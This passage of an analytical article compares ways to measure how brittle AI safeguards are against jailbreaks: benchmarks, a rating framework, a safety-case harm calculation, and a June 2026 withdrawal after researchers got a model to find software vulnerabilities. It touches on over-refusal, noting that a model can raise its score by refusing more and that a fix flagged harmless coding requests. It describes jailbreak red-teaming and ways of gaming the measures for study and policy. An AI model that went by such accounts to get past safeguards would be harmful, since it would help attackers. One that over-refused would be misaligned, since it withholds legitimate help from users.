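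Judge error could account for much of the average gap. This doesn't prove that the jailbreaks had no effect, since the judge may behave differently on the benchmark than on those 921 items. Goel and colleagues accept that the judge isn't accurate enough for a finished benchmark, and grade models relative to a reference model to reduce the effect of noise. That helps with errors that affect all models equally, but not with errors that depend on how a particular model writes.

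The draft also doesn't measure effort. Each prompt gets a fixed set of attacks, and the score is an average over them. Goel and colleagues say it isn't an assessment of risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a paper from FAR.AI, proposes a second format, which reports separate results for a model with and without its safeguards. The paper illustrates this with older models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70% to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 45%. When FAR.AI turned the questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them, and o1 and Gemini with fewer than 15%.

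Compliance rates alone would put o1 and Gemini in the same class, although a successful jailbreak of o1 would give an attacker better help with chemistry. The figures for compliance and capability don't measure how hard that jailbreak would be to find, so a third figure is needed for elicitation effort. Outsiders would also need access to versions without safeguards, which FAR.AI wants developers to give to government institutes. FAR.AI's own illustration instead used harmless questions to the released models.

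The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The framework covers cyberattacks and gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. The table shows the two ends of each scale, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes them.

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
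| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Close to what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

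The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how far the other three can move it. Without this limit, a simple sum could rank a harmless jailbreak above a serious one. A jailbreak that offers nothing new, but that anyone can find and use, might score 0, 1, 3 and 3, a total of 7. One that gives an expert team the model's full abilities across several kinds of attack, but is very hard to find, might score 3, 3, 0 and 0, a total of 6.

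This format works well for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it can't rank models. A model has no ratings if nobody has attacked it, and may have dozens if skilled people have attacked it for months. The score for ease of discovery comes closest to measuring elicitation effort, but it has only four levels and no unit, so a model that takes an hour to break could share a level with one that takes a day. The Forum is accepting comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

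Capability gain also depends on what other tools exist at the time. A similar draft, published by Anthropic in July 2026, illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would now score zero because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. A moving baseline is useful for responding to a threat today, but it makes ratings from different years unsuitable for tracking whether models have become harder to break.

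### From a curve to a decision

A brittleness test can report a degree even though the developer's decision to release a model is yes or no. To make that decision, the developer needs a threshold on the measured quantity and a reason for putting it there. Speed limits work the same way, setting a threshold on a speed that is measured on a continuous scale.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through how to choose one. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns an imaginary assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm.

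The developer first pays a red team, people who attack the system with permission, to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. This produces a curve for each red teamer showing how many requests they had got the system to answer after a given number of hours. Account bans would interrupt the work, so the red teamers keep their accounts, and the developer adds time to their totals for each ban they would have received. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

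Experts then estimate how many people attempt this kind of harm each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success does. From these the developer calculates

expected harm per year = attempts × damage per success × average chance of success

Safeguards reduce the last term. Someone who would need t hours of work with an unprotected assistant needs t hours plus the time to get past the safeguards, and many will give up first. The developer subtracts the harm expected without the assistant from the harm expected with it, and releases the assistant only if the difference is below a threshold T.

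A made-up example shows how measured effort can inform a decision. Suppose there are 50 attempts a year, each success does $100 million of damage, and attackers persist for four months on average. Each month of work raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points without an AI assistant and by 1 point with an unprotected one. Expected harm is then $20 million a year without the assistant and $200 million with it. If safeguards make attackers take k months to achieve what they could in one month with the unprotected assistant, expected harm is $200 million divided by k.

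| Months needed for one month's progress (k) | Expected harm per year | Harm added by the assistant | Release if T is $30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no safeguards) | $200 million | $180 million | No |
| 2 | $100 million | $80 million | No |
| 5 | $40 million | $20 million | Yes |

The answer changes at k = 4, where attackers spend three months on evasion for every month of useful work. If the red team's results fit any k from 3 to 6, a cautious developer would use 3 and withhold the model. Clymer and colleagues recommend cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution leads to false alarms and needless costs.

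The same numbers can justify different decisions about different kinds of release. If attackers could download the weights and strip out the safeguards at little cost, k would be close to 1, and the developer would have to withhold the weights of a model that it could safely offer as a service. A pass/fail test of the service would not reveal this. Developers can publish a safety framework that commits them to thresholds in advance. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for such a framework, drawn mainly from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

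The developer must also be able to revise a decision to release, because someone may find a universal jailbreak the next day. In the safety case, the red team keeps working after release, and the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access once it sees the risk rising towards the threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices need a long time to complete an attempt, so responding within a month was fast enough.

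That reasoning fails for harm that takes only a few requests or a few days, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave unsolved. They also consider only novice attackers with less than $30,000, so the argument doesn't cover a criminal gang or a government. They call the calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. Nobody has good data on how many people attempt a biological attack each year or when they give up, and a tenfold error in either number would outweigh most differences in measured effort. Still, a developer who releases a model after a pass/fail test is relying on guesses about the same quantities, and nobody can check those guesses unless the developer writes them down.

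### The June 2026 withdrawal

The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows what can happen when a government has only a verdict to act on. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

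Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals and users outside the United States from both models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

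Fable 5 failed on a pass/fail test, because someone got past a safeguard, but the failure looks much less serious when judged by how much capability the jailbreak added. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and reports that several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. On the scales that Anthropic and the Forum later proposed, the capability gain would be zero, however easy the jailbreak was to use.

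Anthropic is not a neutral source, and it drafted its scale after the event. There is limited outside support for its assessment. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had received the Amazon report from Anthropic, told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Moussouris thought the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ordinarily ask.

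The government's best defence is that it had to act on what it knew. Three days after the launch of a very capable model, a narrow jailbreak might have been the first sign of a broad one, and grading a jailbreak properly takes time. But the most important comparison, putting the same requests to older models, should take days at most. A rule agreed in advance could have required that comparison before a general shutdown, with a narrower restriction in the meantime.

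The verdict also shaped Anthropic's fix, a filter trained to block the reported technique. It does so in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The 99% figure covers one known attack, and attackers can change their methods, so it is weak evidence of how much effort the next jailbreak would take. If Anthropic's account is right, users lost some legitimate help so that the company could block something Haiku 4.5 would do anyway.

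### Gaming the measure and switching models

Once a measure of brittleness affects sales or regulation, developers have a reason to improve their scores without making their models less brittle. The easiest way is to train on the test prompts. To prevent this, MLCommons keeps a hidden set of prompts for its main safety benchmark, and Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of requests that threaten national security or public safety, includes private prompts. However, MLCommons' draft jailbreak test uses practice prompts that developers can study.

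A developer can also raise a model's score by making it refuse more. Fortress pairs each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one and reports how often a model refuses the harmless ones.

Measures of effort can make a model look less brittle than it is. FAR.AI's cost estimates include the price of using the model, so a developer could raise the estimated cost of a jailbreak by charging customers more. Reports should therefore give the number of tries alongside the dollar figure, since pricing doesn't change it. A developer that runs its own tests could also hire a weak red team, whose long search without a jailbreak would make the model look strong. To prevent this, Clymer and colleagues recommend paying red teamers well for each success, choosing people with no shares in the company, and training the safeguards on their attempts only where real attackers would face the same fixes.

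A model that resists common jailbreaks is safer against unskilled attackers, so patching known attacks isn't always gaming the score. FAR.AI published a minimum standard with its leaderboard because it wants developers to block these jailbreaks. The score is misleading only if people treat it as a measure of resistance to new attacks. To keep it informative, testers need to add attacks that developers haven't seen and then retest older models, so that a change in the attacks isn't mistaken for a change in the models.

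Public rankings could also help attackers by showing them which model to try first. FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report and showed developers the full version beforehand. The ranking itself probably helps attackers little, since anyone who can find a jailbreak for $58 can identify the weak model without it.

Attackers who switch to the capable model with the weakest safeguards cause a deeper problem for safety cases. A developer that improves its own safeguards may not make these attackers' work any harder. It may even be able to claim that a poorly safeguarded model is harmless, because Clymer and colleagues count only the harm that an assistant adds to the existing level of risk. That level would presumably include whatever attackers can already do with rival models.

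If a rival in the made-up example already sells an equally capable assistant with k = 2, attackers can use it to cause $100 million of harm a year. A second assistant with k = 2 then adds no harm, although it would have added $80 million a year and failed the test if it had been the only one. Each developer could truthfully show that withdrawing its own product would not reduce the harm, even though the two products together add $80 million a year. The Forum's moving baseline has the same flaw, because every weak model on the market lowers the capability gain from jailbreaking the others.

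Regulators could avoid this by fixing the baseline, for example at the tools available before any assistant of this kind existed. They would then hold each developer responsible for harm that attackers could cause without its product, which is hard to justify to the developer but may be the only way to make any developer improve.
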